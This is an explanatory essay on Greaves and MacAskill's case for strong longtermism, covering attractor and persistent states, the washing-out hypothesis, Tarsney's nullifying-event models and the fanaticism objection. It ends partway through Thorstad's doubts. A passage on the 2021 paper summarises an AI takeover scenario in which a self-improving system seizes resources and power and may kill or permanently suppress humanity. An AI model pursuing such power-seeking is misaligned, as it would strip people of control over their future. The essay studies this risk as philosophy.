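# Greaves and MacAskill on Attractor States: Do the Effects of Our Actions Last or Wash Out?

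## 2019: the worry that effects fade, and the attractor-state reply

Strong longtermism is the view that what matters most about our present actions is how they affect the far future. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argued for it in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2019), a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. They rewrote the paper in 2021, and it came out in 2025 as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. They define the far future as everything from some surprisingly distant date onwards, for example 100 years after the decision. Plain longtermism is the view that we should be particularly concerned with how that future goes. According to the strong version, the best option overall in a wide class of decisions is one of a fairly small set of options whose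 very long-run effects are best, and effects in the first hundred years mostly serve to break ties.

The idea had forerunners. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that total utilitarians, who want the sum of well-being to be as large as possible, should above all raise the chance that humanity settles the stars, because so many people could then live. In his 2013 doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Nick Beckstead argued from somewhat broader assumptions that what matters most is the general trajectory of our descendants over millions, billions and trillions of years. One easily overlooked premise of his argument is that some actions open to humanity would be expected to shape that trajectory in "not-ridiculously-small ways". A vast future would make such actions valuable, but its size is no evidence that they exist. Much of the 2019 paper defends this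 premise.

### Shivani's $10,000

Greaves and MacAskill's test case is Shivani, a philanthropist who has $10,000 and wants to spend it on whatever project would most improve the world. They judge her options ex ante, by the information available when she decides, rather than ex post, by what actually happens. For most of the paper, their ex ante measure is expected value, the average of the values of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) explain this to general readers with a lottery ticket that has a 1% chance of winning £300. Its expected value is £3, even though the ticket pays either £300 or nothing.

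Suppose Shivani compares two options. Let t be the length of the near future and T the point at which the whole account closes. ΔS is the average difference in expected value between the options, per unit of time, during the near future. ΔL is the average difference over all the time after that. If the value of a whole history is the sum of the values of its moments, the options differ in total by

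t·ΔS + (T − t)·ΔL

The second term multiplies what may be a very small number by a very long time. Greaves and MacAskill set t at 100 years and assume a 1% chance that civilisation lasts a billion years with a constant population. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, or 100,000 times the near future, so the long-run term is larger if ΔL exceeds about 1/100,000 of ΔS. They call that a very low bar. (They word the comparison "per millennium", which looks like a slip, because the figure fits a near future of one century, and a thousand-year near future would give roughly 1/10,000.) Since the ten million years already accounts for the 1% chance, ΔL must mean the average difference while civilisation still exists.

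The sum also gives a unit of well-being the same weight whenever it comes. If well-being were instead discounted at 1% a year, an endless, constant stream of it would have about 63% of its total value in the first century. Greaves and MacAskill know of no moral philosopher who would defend discounting well-being merely because it comes later.

Greaves and MacAskill need only one suitable option to make their case. Suppose the best long-run gain available to Shivani is 10 units and the best short-run gain is 1 unit, both measured against leaving the money in the bank. An option that gave up more than 1 unit of the long-run gain could not make up the loss in the short run, so the best option overall must deliver at least 9 of the 10 units. This assumes that none of the options does serious net harm in the short run. They still have to show that an option with a large enough ΔL exists.

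### The washing-out hypothesis

Perhaps none of our actions has lasting effects. A long future multiplies ΔL, but ΔL is the average difference between two options over that future. If the difference shrinks over time, a longer future also lowers the average.

Greaves and MacAskill call this worry the washing-out hypothesis and regard it as the most serious objection to their view. The hypothesis is that the effects of one's actions, measured as differences in value, decay with time, and do so fast enough that the short-term effects tend to dominate the total over all time. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) define the hypothesis explicitly in terms of expected value, so that the expected difference in value between the available actions at each instant decays with time.

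Suppose an action makes the world better by 1 unit a year at first, and the difference halves every 50 years. Over all time it yields about 72 units (50 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). Three quarters of that, 54 units, comes in the first century, and less than a ten-thousandth of a unit comes after the first thousand years. Suppose a second action makes the world better by only 0.001 units a year, but does so for a million years. It yields a tenth of a unit in the first century and 1,000 units in total. Judged on the first century alone, the fading action looks more than 500 times better, although the lasting one does about 14 times as much good over the whole period.

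The objection works only if the effects fade fast enough. Suppose the yearly difference falls to a half after 50 years, a third after 100, a quarter after 150 and so on. The first century then yields 55 units, nearly the same as in the halving case, but the total over a million years is about 495, so most of the value lies in the far future even though the effect keeps shrinking.

The hypothesis has to be about expected differences, because it is false of actual ones. Crossing the road a moment later can hold up a driver, which can change when a couple conceive, and so which child they have and who descends from them. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even trivial acts have long-run effects of this kind, which almost certainly outweigh the short-run ones. But nobody can tell beforehand whether those effects will be good or bad. An extra person born several centuries from now might be unusually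 good or unusually bad, and when one compares two trivial acts the possibilities plausibly cancel. An actual difference can therefore last indefinitely while the expected difference is close to zero from the start. Shivani has to choose before she knows the outcome, so only the expected difference can guide her.

Greaves and MacAskill agree that the washing-out hypothesis is true of many trivial decisions, such as whether to click one's fingers. They deny that it is true of Shivani's decision, since she can look for exceptions. In the later version they add that it would be too pessimistic to think that work with a definite aim is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That seems fair, but it only gives the expected difference a direction, without making that difference last.

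### The attractor-state recipe

In reply to the worry that effects fade, Greaves and MacAskill offer what they call a recipe. It starts with the space of every exact state the world could be in at a given moment. The history of the universe is a path through this space. The 2019 paper defines an attractor state as a subset of the space, containing many such momentary states, that the world tends to stay in for an extremely long time once it enters. The world still changes as generations come and go, but it remains within the subset. Greaves and colleagues, who use the later name "persistent state", compare the world to a golf ball on a windy putting green. Each gust rolls the ball somewhere else on the turf, but if it drops into a hole, it stays there.

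Most ordinary benefits don't move the world into an attractor state. Later events can override the effects of a good harvest, or of a subsidy that the next government cancels, so these effects don't meet the persistence requirement.

The recipe requires at least two attractor states because, if there were only one, the world would tend to end up in it sooner or later whatever Shivani did, and her money could change little except when that happened.

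The states must also differ significantly in average goodness. Some conventions last for centuries without meeting this condition. For example, the side of the road people drive on may be very hard to change once everyone has settled on it, but if left and right work equally well, the choice doesn't affect how good the world is.

The world must also not yet be in any of the attractor states, and it must be fairly likely to settle into one in the foreseeable future. Once it is in such a state, an attempt to change it will usually cause a disturbance that dies away, because the world tends to stay in that state. If someone acts far too early, countless other events can intervene before the world settles. Greaves and MacAskill think their thesis is less likely to hold for a philanthropist who lived 100 or 1,000 years ago, when the technology that might make a regime permanent was not in prospect.

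Finally, Shivani must be able to do something now that changes the probability of ending up in a better state rather than a worse one. Clicking her fingers doesn't meet this condition. It may turn out to have decided which hole the ball fell into, but on the evidence available beforehand, it makes neither hole more likely.

When all the conditions hold, an action can behave like the steady action in the worked example. Suppose two attractor states differ in value by 1 unit a year and either would last a million years. An action that raises the probability of the better one by a tenth of a percentage point has an expected value of 0.001 units a year for a million years, or 1,000 units in total. Shivani will probably never learn whether so small a shift mattered, but under these assumptions its expected effect doesn't shrink over time.

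This also changes what Shivani has to forecast. The usual objection, as Greaves and colleagues put it, is that nobody can foresee the effects of an action decades from now in so complex a world, let alone centuries. That is right for a golf ball out on the turf, but predicting where a ball on the lip of a hole will end up takes only a forecast for the next few seconds and some knowledge of holes. Shivani likewise needs to estimate the chance of a near-term event, how much her money would change that chance, and how long the result would last, but not how people will live in the year 50,000.

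To estimate persistence, she must still make the bold claim that nothing over an enormous stretch of history will undo the state. She must also be right that the state she favours would remain the better of the two on average. She cannot use the recipe to make either judgement. Read as a conditional, the recipe is close to true by definition, since persistence is part of what "attractor state" means. Greaves and MacAskill say plainly that whether any real option fits it is an empirical question, and then turn to their candidates, among them human extinction, a world government and advanced artificial intelligence.

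### Advancing progress by a year

The 2019 paper also describes a way to affect the far future that needs no attractor state. Suppose a beneficial technology arrives early, so that the world reaches in 2029 the level of progress it would otherwise have reached in 2030, and progress then continues just as it would have a year later. For as long as conditions keep improving, people at every later date are slightly better off than they would have been.

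Advancing progress by one period is worth the length of that period times the difference in value between the last period and the first. For example, suppose four successive years have values of 10, 11, 12 and 13, and then history ends. Advancing progress by a year changes the values to 11, 12, 13 and 13, with one extra year in the final condition. The total rises from 46 to 49. The middle years cancel, so the gain of 3 is the value of the last year minus the value of the first.

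An advance in progress can last without an attractor state to hold the world in place. Every later stage of progress arrives sooner, and the lead lasts because later progress starts from the point that earlier progress reached. This is also a strong assumption. Toby Ord (2024), in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, points out that if only some fields jump ahead, the others may hold them back, so getting the full effect requires advancing every part of civilisation together.

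On cautious assumptions, the gain is modest anyway. If the population per century stays fixed and people's capacity for well-being remains similar to ours, Greaves and MacAskill expect well-being to level off within the next few thousand years. If that plateau is three times as good as the present, a year's advance is worth two present years, however long the plateau lasts, because the histories with and without the advance are the same from when both reach the plateau until the very end. The gain is enormous only if the future becomes far more populous than the present, or its people far better off. If there were 10^17 people at the end of civilisation, living lives ten times as good as today's, one additional year would be worth more than 100,000 times the whole lives of everyone now alive.

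Whether the effect is positive or negative depends on how history ends. The world gains an extra final year only if the end date doesn't depend on progress, as when humanity survives until the sun burns out. If progress causes the end, say through the invention of some fatal technology, then the end also comes a year early. In the example, the sequence becomes 11, 12, 13, and the world loses the year worth 10 without gaining one at the end. Greaves and MacAskill mention this in a footnote, and Ord builds his paper on it. He compares it to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

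Ord does not conclude that advancing progress is bad. Suppose humanity's final years are ten times as good as present ones. Advancing progress by a year then gains the equivalent of nine present years if the end date is fixed, and loses one if the end also comes a year earlier. A chance of just over 10% that the date is fixed would therefore make the advance worthwhile in expectation. But this estimate depends on what will eventually end humanity, and very little is known about that. In their 2021 reply to the washing-out hypothesis, Greaves and MacAskill dropped the argument from advancing progress and argued from lasting states instead.

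## Which states are said to last: the examples and figures from 2019 to 2025

Human extinction is the clearest example of a lasting state, because there is almost no chance that humans would evolve again. Even people who think that most effects wash out often make an exception for it. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill writes that if only extinction has permanent effects, anyone who cares about the far future should work on preventing it and spend much less effort on improving the future in other ways.

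Extinction is permanent, but preventing it has a lasting effect only if humanity then survives for a long time. If an asteroid would kill everyone in 2100, and a pandemic would otherwise do so in 2110, deflecting the asteroid gains only ten years. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill called survival an attractor state "to a lesser extent", because humanity faces grave risks but has a strong tendency to persist. In 2021 they added estimates of how long it might persist. Judging by natural causes alone, our species can expect at least another 87,000 years. Mammal species last between 0.5 and 6 million years on average, and the Earth should stay habitable for humans for about a billion years. But while our species' long survival is evidence about the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, it provides hardly any evidence about engineered viruses or advanced AI, which are newer and which Greaves and MacAskill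 consider more dangerous.

The extinction case doesn't quite fit the recipe, which starts from a world that is not yet in any lasting state. The world is already in one, human survival. On the putting green, the ball is already in a hole, and a strong gust could blow it into a worse one. An action that reduces the risk from one extinction threat can still be very valuable, but its value depends on how many other threats are coming.

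### Why the case needs more than extinction

How bad extinction would be depends on population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes that differ in who exists or how many people exist. Greaves and MacAskill start from total utilitarianism. On this view, if future lives are good on average, extinction loses the value of all of them. If there are 10^14 lives to come, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives.

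Many philosophers reject the premise that extinction would be a vast loss. Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist, so none of them is worse off. The people who die in the catastrophe are worse off, but they number in the billions, while the argument relies on quadrillions of future lives. Some philosophers add an asymmetry, on which the misery of a possible life counts against creating it but its happiness doesn't count in favour. If both views are right, extinction might even be good. People who add up well-being across all lives could also reject the premise if they give suffering extra weight or expect future lives to be bad on average.

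Greaves and MacAskill are sympathetic to the total view, but in 2019 they call the argument from extinction "relatively fragile" for these reasons, so they also look for ways to improve the far future given that humanity survives. Most person-affecting theorists agree that it is good to raise the well-being of future people, even if doing so changes which people are born. The exception is a "narrow" version on which two outcomes with different populations cannot be compared. Greaves and MacAskill reject it because it would leave far too many outcomes incomparable. They don't calculate figures for these rival theories, so the claim that the far future would still matter more under them rests on the size of the margin under total utilitarianism.

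### Climate, world government and AI in 2019

Climate change is Greaves and MacAskill's first example that doesn't involve extinction. A hotter climate could slow economic growth, leaving every later generation poorer, or reduce the number of people the Earth can support. It could also permanently destroy species and coral reefs. In a footnote, they express doubt about the example because they find it unclear whether the main harm would be a climate that is permanently worse for people or a costly but limited period of adaptation. If it is mainly adaptation, the climate would stay different for a very long time but the difference in well-being would fade, and the recipe requires a lasting difference in value. They give no figure for climate change.

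A world government is a better fit. It might grow out of the United Nations, follow a third world war, or result from one country dominating the rest. Governments have often fallen to foreign rivals, and a world government would have none. They have also fallen to revolutions and coups, which surveillance and AI-controlled armies might prevent. Some constitutions would serve people much better than others, for instance by not favouring the few nations that were powerful when the government was founded. Shivani could fund research on political decision-making, or set up a fund to be spent later on political pressure, when the institutions are taking shape.

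Greaves and MacAskill put numbers on this. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a transition to a world government in the next century. Suppose also that $1 billion of grants, spent on preventing war between great powers and on learning how to design institutions, would make the average life under that government 0.1% better, with a 0.1% chance that the gain lasts until the end of civilisation. With 10^15 lives to come, the expected gain is

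0.01 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 10^15 = 10^7

which is the equivalent of ten million lives for $1 billion, or 100 lives for Shivani's $10,000 if the effect is proportional to spending. The same money would save about three lives through the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets, at the $3,500 per life that they take from the charity evaluator GiveWell.

The two options tie if the chance of lasting falls from 0.1% to about 0.003%, or one in 35,000. The 10^15 lives come from a 1% chance that civilisation continues for a billion years, so "until the end of civilisation" here means for a billion years. It is hard to see how anyone could tell a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 35,000 over such a period.

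The result depends mostly on the assumption that $1 billion could make everybody on Earth 0.1% better off, and less on permanence than it seems to. At the break-even point, the gain reaches an expected 29 billion or so people, roughly as many as would live in 290 years at 10 billion a century. So if a world government did come about, a gain that was certain to last 290 years and then vanished would do as much good as bednets. Someone who doubts the conclusion has at least as much reason to question the 0.1% figure as the one for persistence.

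Advanced AI is the third example. Unlike a person, the code that determines an AI system's goals can last indefinitely, because it can be copied from one machine to the next. If such systems were more intelligent than humans, they would probably have great control over human affairs, and people might be unable to change their goals once they were running. Shivani could fund technical or policy work before then. Greaves and MacAskill named OpenAI as one place to send money, and it has since become one of the largest commercial AI developers. They supposed that $1 billion could reduce the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001%. If there were 10^15 future lives, her $10,000 would then be worth 100,000 lives, a thousand times as much as in the world-government case.

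### From "attractor" to "persistent" states

When Greaves and MacAskill rewrote the paper in 2021, they kept the same general approach but changed its conditions. They had required that the world tend to stay in a state. They now require that its expected stay be extremely long, and they call such a state persistent. They had also required that the world be "fairly likely" to settle into one of these states in the foreseeable future, but now require only that it "might" do so.

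The first change allows states that will probably end soon to qualify. Suppose a state has a 99% chance of ending within a century and a 1% chance of lasting a billion years. The world does not tend to stay in this state, but its expected duration is about ten million years. The change excludes very few states that qualified before, because a state that is very likely to last a million years also has an expected duration close to a million years or more.

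The new wording most strengthens the case for counting human survival as persistent. Someone who thinks that humanity will probably destroy itself this century can still count survival as persistent, provided there is some chance of a very long future. This is because a small chance of a vast future can raise the expected number of future people far more than a large chance of extinction lowers it. Greaves and MacAskill point out that being 50% sure there will be no future people only halves the expected number, while a 1% credence in a trillion people per century for 100 million years makes it about 100 times larger than it would be with 10 billion people per century for a million years.

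The world-government calculation already met the looser conditions. A 1% chance of a transition is hardly "fairly likely", and a gain with a 0.1% chance of lasting doesn't tend to last. But a 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years gives an expected duration of a million years. The new definition therefore fits the argument Greaves and MacAskill were already making, but it weakens the recipe. In 2019 a reader could take the recipe to mean that the effects of the right action would probably last. In the 2021 version the effects may well disappear, and the expected value comes from the small chance that they don't.

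Greaves and MacAskill also changed the scope of the thesis, and now claim that strong longtermism holds in "the most important decision situations facing agents today". Their main case is a society deciding how to spend its money, and Shivani's case comes later. Climate change is no longer one of the worked examples, and world government appears only in a footnote about the risk that it might be totalitarian.

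AI is now the main example besides extinction, in two scenarios. In a takeover, people build an AI system about as capable as a human, and it designs better versions of itself until it far exceeds human abilities. It then seizes resources and power because these help with almost any goal, and it might kill everyone or suppress them permanently. In an entrenchment scenario, an authoritarian country builds such a system well before its rivals and uses it to dominate the world. AI police and soldiers protect the leader from rebellions and coups. Before dying, the leader hands power to an AI successor with the same goals. The successor might have learned those goals from the leader's behaviour, or it might run on a digital copy of the leader's brain. Greaves and MacAskill argue that such rule could last as long as civilisation does.

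These futures could have large populations. An AI ruler that wanted to build temples or do research would have a reason to settle other star systems and keep a huge workforce. The workers might themselves be AI systems, which Greaves and MacAskill think could have moral status, so how well their lives went would matter. Because the population would be vast whichever ruler won, these futures provide the required examples that don't involve extinction.

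### Lives saved per $100

In their 2021 paper, Greaves and MacAskill compare each option with bednets, which they now expect to save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They use three estimates of the number of future lives. The lowest is 10^14, the total if 10 billion people live on Earth per century for a million years. The second is 10^18, and a one-in-a-billion chance that humans settle the solar system is enough to reach it in expectation. Their main estimate is 10^24, which they consider the lowest anyone could reasonably believe, because even a small chance of settling the galaxy contributes far more.

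The last column of the table gives the number of future lives at which each option would do exactly as much good as bednets. This number follows from their figures for cost and risk.

| Use of $100 | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 future lives | 10^14 future lives | Future lives needed to match bednets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | 9 × 10^16 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 | 1.4 × 10^14 |
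| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 | 2.5 × 10^10 |
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | – |

The asteroid figure has the firmest basis. The chance that an asteroid at least 10 km across hits the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that warning would reduce that chance by a twentieth. Finding the remaining asteroids would cost up to $1.2 billion. The Spaceguard Survey, an earlier search that NASA began in 1996, cost $71 million by 2012 and reduced the risk about 1,800 times as much per dollar as finding the rest would. Even on the lowest estimate, it was worth 0.05 lives per $100, twice as much as bednets, but that work has already been done.

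Greaves and MacAskill use Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates of the chance of an extinction-level pandemic within a century, which range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. They set aside the method that gave the highest estimates and average the other two to get about 1 in 22,000. They then assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce this risk by 1%. On the lowest estimate, pandemic prevention does slightly less good per dollar than bednets. They consider $250 billion the extreme upper end of the cost, and a cost one-third lower would reverse the result.

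AI safety is the only one of the three that still beats bednets on the lowest estimate, by a factor of 4,000, but the inputs are judgements. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of this work. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction in the next century, and they estimate that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert at least 1% of such catastrophes. The 0.1% looks cautious next to the median answer of 5% from 352 AI researchers in a survey that Grace and colleagues published in 2018. No survey or past result supports the 1%. On the lowest estimate, AI safety would still match bednets if $1 billion averted only 1 in 400,000 catastrophes. That is far below 1%, but nobody has solved this problem before, so it is hard to say how low a reasonable estimate could go.

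The AI figure is also weak evidence about lasting states, because on these inputs the option would match bednets with only 25 billion future lives, about 250 years' worth. Asteroid detection would need 9 × 10^16 lives, so it does depend on humanity lasting a very long time. The AI figure also counts catastrophes that total utilitarians would rate as at least as bad as extinction. For readers who turned to AI because they don't regard extinction as a vast loss, it would have to be recalculated from the scenarios in which people or other beings live on under a bad ruler.

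Some of the supporting facts have changed since 2020. Greaves and MacAskill called AI safety extremely neglected because Open Philanthropy, the only major foundation with a focus on it, then spent under $30 million a year, and because the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind were small. AI safety has grown a great deal since, so a further $1 billion would no longer go into a nearly empty field, where money usually does the most good. The researchers who answered the 2018 survey had also seen nothing like present AI systems. These changes could raise or lower the value of another $100, because the field is less neglected but the danger may be closer. Greaves and MacAskill concede that neglect is crucial to their argument, and say they aren't sure strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects.

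### Paying for research, or saving the money

If none of these options beats bednets on present evidence, Greaves and MacAskill's fallback in both versions of the paper is to fund research into which options would. Shivani might think it very likely that at least one way of influencing the far future is much better than bednets, without knowing which one. Suppose that $1 million of research has a 10% chance of finding an option ten times as good as bednets per dollar, and that donors would then move $100 million from bednets to that option. In expectation, the research does as much good as $90 million spent on bednets. It would do no good if donors ignored the results, and Greaves and MacAskill's claim is conditional on later donors or governments taking notice.

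The other fallback is to save money until a good enough opportunity to benefit the far future appears. A philanthropist could set up a foundation, or a society could set up a sovereign wealth fund, with a constitution that allows it to pay out only then. The money would earn compound returns in the meantime, and the constitution is meant to reduce the risk that a later government misuses it. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) observe that the standard case for longtermism concerns only a small set of risks, and they consider this kind of saving, called patient philanthropy, as one way to widen it.

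Given these options, Greaves and MacAskill think a critic who says that effects wash out would have to show two things: that nothing society can do now has more than a negligible effect on the expected value of the far future, and that it is nearly certain that no action with a larger effect will become available later or be found through research. That is a lot to show case by case, but a critic might have a general reason to think that effects fade, for instance that every human institution has eventually collapsed or changed beyond recognition. Such a reason would count against all the options at once, including those that research has yet to find. It would also count against the fund, which would have to keep its purpose through centuries of waiting.

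### The 2025 chapter

Like the 2021 version, the chapter in the open-access volume that Greaves and colleagues edited argues first that the expected number of future lives is vast and then that people can affect how those lives go. It still includes extinction and permanent totalitarian rule among the outcomes to prevent, and still presents research and saving as the fallback.

MacAskill has added candidates in other work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, is about a period in which AI speeds up research so much that a century of technological progress takes a few years. They expect hard-to-reverse decisions in that period, including how to deal with AI-enabled autocracies, who gets the resources of space, and how to treat digital beings. In his paper for Forethought, he adds the first immortal people and the ability to redesign oneself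 in lasting ways. He isn't very confident that any of this will happen, but thinks it likely enough that trying to steer it is very valuable.

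## How long must a state last? Tarsney's model and Thorstad's doubts

Even if the better of two states would last for a million years, putting the world into it may achieve little. If the world would soon have left the worse state anyway, the action only brought the change forward. Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, a 2023 article in the journal Synthese, makes this an explicit condition. He considers attempts to put the world into some state S when it would otherwise have been in S's complement, meaning any state other than S. Such an attempt has four requirements:

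- **Importance:** S is significantly better than its complement at any given time, in expectation.
- **Tractability:** people can significantly raise the chance of S.
- **Persistence:** S tends to last.
- **Complement persistence:** the complement tends to last too.

Importance and tractability match two conditions of the attractor-state recipe, that the states differ in value and that Shivani can affect which one comes about. Persistence is part of the definition of an attractor state. Complement persistence corresponds to the requirement that there be at least two such states, but it is a stronger condition. On the putting green, a ball that misses the better hole may roll on the turf for a while and then drop into that hole anyway. The complement includes the turf as well as the other holes, so the ball might not stay in the complement even if every hole is deep.

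### Events that cancel an effect

Tarsney models the threat to a lasting effect as "exogenous nullifying events", which put the world into a state S or its complement, whatever anyone did earlier. If S is the survival of intelligent civilisation, a negative event, such as a self-destructive war or a lethal pathogen, would put the world into the complement. A positive event would put the world into S. For example, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after humans die out, or a civilisation from elsewhere might settle the region. "Exogenous" means only that the action in question doesn't change the chance of these events, so humans can still cause them.

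After the first event of either kind, the state of the world no longer depends on what the action achieved. A two-state example shows how quickly this erodes an advantage. Suppose the world leaves the better state with probability a per century, and the worse state with probability b. A world that starts in the better state has a chance of 1 − a of being there a century later, and a world that starts in the worse state has a chance of b. The head start has therefore shrunk from 1 to 1 − a − b. Each further century multiplies it by the same factor, so after t centuries it is

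(1 − a − b)^t

Over all centuries, starting in the better state rather than the worse one adds 1/(a + b) centuries' worth of the difference in value between them. If both rates are 1%, that is 50 centuries' worth. An action that raises the chance of starting in the better state by a tenth of a percentage point then adds the equivalent of five years' worth.

The rate at which a good state would end and the rate at which the world would reach it anyway matter equally. Suppose a good constitution would last 1,000 centuries on average, but the world has a 50% chance per century of adopting it anyway. Adopting it now would gain only about two centuries of its benefits, and making it even more durable would add almost nothing. Preventing extinction makes a much longer-lasting difference because a replacement for human civilisation is so unlikely to arise. Tarsney thinks it safe to assume that replacements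 arise at a rate of no more than one in a million per year.

### A million dollars for health or survival

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. The first is to fund public health programmes in poor countries, which would yield about 10,000 healthy life-years. The second is to reduce existential risk, for example through pandemic research, and here he counts only benefits that arise more than 1,000 years from now.

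He chooses a very low figure for how much the second grant would help. He assumes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for the next thousand years, the chance of surviving that long would rise by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by p = 2 × 10^−14.

In the Earth-bound model, civilisation stays at its present size for up to T = 500 million years. With v for the value of civilisation per year and r for the combined yearly rate of nullifying events, the grant is worth

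p · v · ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt

The term e^(−rt) is the continuous version of the shrinking advantage in the two-state example. Tarsney sets v at 6 billion healthy life-years per year, so the survival grant gains 0.00012 of a healthy life-year for each year that its effect lasts. It needs about 83 million such years to match the public health grant, and the two grants tie when r is about 0.000000012 a year. Even with no nullifying events, the survival grant would be only six times as good.

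In the other model, humanity starts settling the stars in a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. Each settled star adds w = 300 million healthy life-years a year. If n(x) is the number of stars within distance x and s is the speed of settlement, the grant is worth

p · ∫₀ᵀ (v + w · n(st)) e^(−rt) dt

where T is now 10^14 years, roughly when the last stars burn out. The number of stars grows with the cube of time. Over much of the range, halving r therefore doubles how long the effect lasts and gives it eight times as many stars to act on, so the value rises about sixteenfold. The grants tie at about 0.000135 a year, or 1.3% a century.

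| Nullifying events per year | Value with space settlement (public health = 1) | Value if Earth-bound (public health = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

Tarsney thinks 0.000135 is at the high end of plausible rates, so the grant for survival has a good chance of being the better choice if people settle space. The Earth-bound threshold is far more demanding, and the chance that another intelligent species evolves here might alone exceed it. But these results depend on the deliberately low p. If $1 million reduced the risk by one in ten billion, and the solar system supported 100 times as much value as Earth does now, the Earth-bound threshold would rise to 0.006 a year, a rate that Tarsney thinks civilisation could realistically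 stay below.

These figures are for survival. Tarsney expects nullifying events to be more frequent for changes to institutions and values, because people can more easily undo such changes, or make them later if the first attempt fails. He also worries that civilisation might last without staying good, drifting between good and bad political systems, which his models leave out. He doubts that the good and bad periods would cancel out almost exactly, but thinks the possibility deserves study.

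### When nobody knows the rate

Nobody knows r, and averaging over its possible values favours those under which a state lasts a long time. Suppose someone is 99% sure that a state has a 1% chance of ending each century, and 1% sure that the chance is one in a million. The state's expected duration is 100 centuries in the first case and a million in the second, so the average is about 10,100 centuries. The unlikely case accounts for 99% of that average, although there is an even chance that the state will end within about 70 centuries.

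The estimated rate also falls as time passes. If the state still exists after 500 centuries, credence in the stable case should have risen from 1% to about 61%, because a fragile state would probably have ended by then. Tarsney makes the same general point about r.

But the unlikely case adds much value only if the worse state might be just as stable. If we know that the worse state has a 1% chance of ending each century, the same uncertainty about the better state raises the value of a head start only from 50 centuries to about 50.5. Uncertainty about stability can therefore add a lot to the value of preventing extinction, but it is much harder to argue the same for a reform that the world might well adopt later.

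Tarsney applies this kind of averaging to his two models. He thinks anyone should give space settlement at least a one-in-a-thousand chance and, given settlement, should give at least the same chance to a rate of one in a million a year or lower. These probabilities are enough to make the grant for survival about 47 times as good as public health, even with his low p. Nearly all of this value comes from a combination of assumptions that he gives a one-in-a-million chance.

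### The charge of fanaticism

Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it lets tiny chances of huge payoffs outweigh any likely benefit. On Tarsney's low estimate, $1 million spent to improve the far future has only a 2 × 10^−14 chance of making any difference to it. The advantage of this spending over public health might then depend on assumptions with a joint probability of 10^−18 or less. He thinks that with more optimistic but still reasonable inputs, the relevant probability might be 10^−8 or more. He concludes that the case for longtermism survives if one simply maximises expected value, but that it may depend on a willingness to act on such small probabilities.

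Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. Their example is a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save nobody.

Part of their reply comes from Nick Beckstead and Teru Thomas. Start with a benefit that is certain, then offer a gamble with a slightly lower chance of a much larger benefit, and repeat. If each gamble is better than the last, a minute chance of an enormous benefit eventually beats the certain one. Anyone who rejects that result must say that, at some step, no increase in the prize could make up for an arbitrarily small drop in its probability. (They could also deny that "better than" carries over from step to step, which few would want to do.)

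Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the probabilities aren't so small for a whole society. They think spending $1 billion would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. People take precautions against much smaller risks, such as the one-in-a-million chance of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride. The matter is less clear for Shivani, whose $10,000 would have a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting the catastrophe. (The paper gives the cost as $10 billion here, but the one-in-ten-billion figure fits $1 billion.) Greaves and MacAskill tentatively conclude that fanaticism doesn't defeat their argument, partly because intuitions about very small probabilities are unreliable.

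The comparison with cycling counts only the one-in-100,000 chance of averting the catastrophe, but the future must also turn out to be long or populous enough to justify the cost. If that requires settling the galaxy, and the chance of doing so is one in 10,000, even society is acting on odds of one in a billion. The reply works best for AI, where a few centuries of future lives would be enough on Greaves and MacAskill's figures. It is weaker for the remaining asteroids, where the case for spending depends on a vast future as well as a rare impact.

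### Thorstad's three doubts

In *The scope of longtermism*, David Thorstad asks how many decisions strong longtermism holds for. He questions the claim that the best option's expected long-term benefits are larger than the short-term effects of any option. He describes three factors that make this claim less likely to be true, and argues that they are common.

Thorstad calls the first rapid diminution, meaning that the probability of a long-term effect falls quickly as the effect gets larger. The largest effects dominate the expected value if an effect ten times as large is only half as likely, but they barely count if it is a thousand times less likely. He illustrates this with a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives. The chance of saving more than 50 lives is then below one in a million, and astronomical effects add practically nothing. He doesn't claim that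 a bell curve is always the right model. It clearly isn't for an action that might tip the world into a lasting state, so he needs evidence that such actions are rare.

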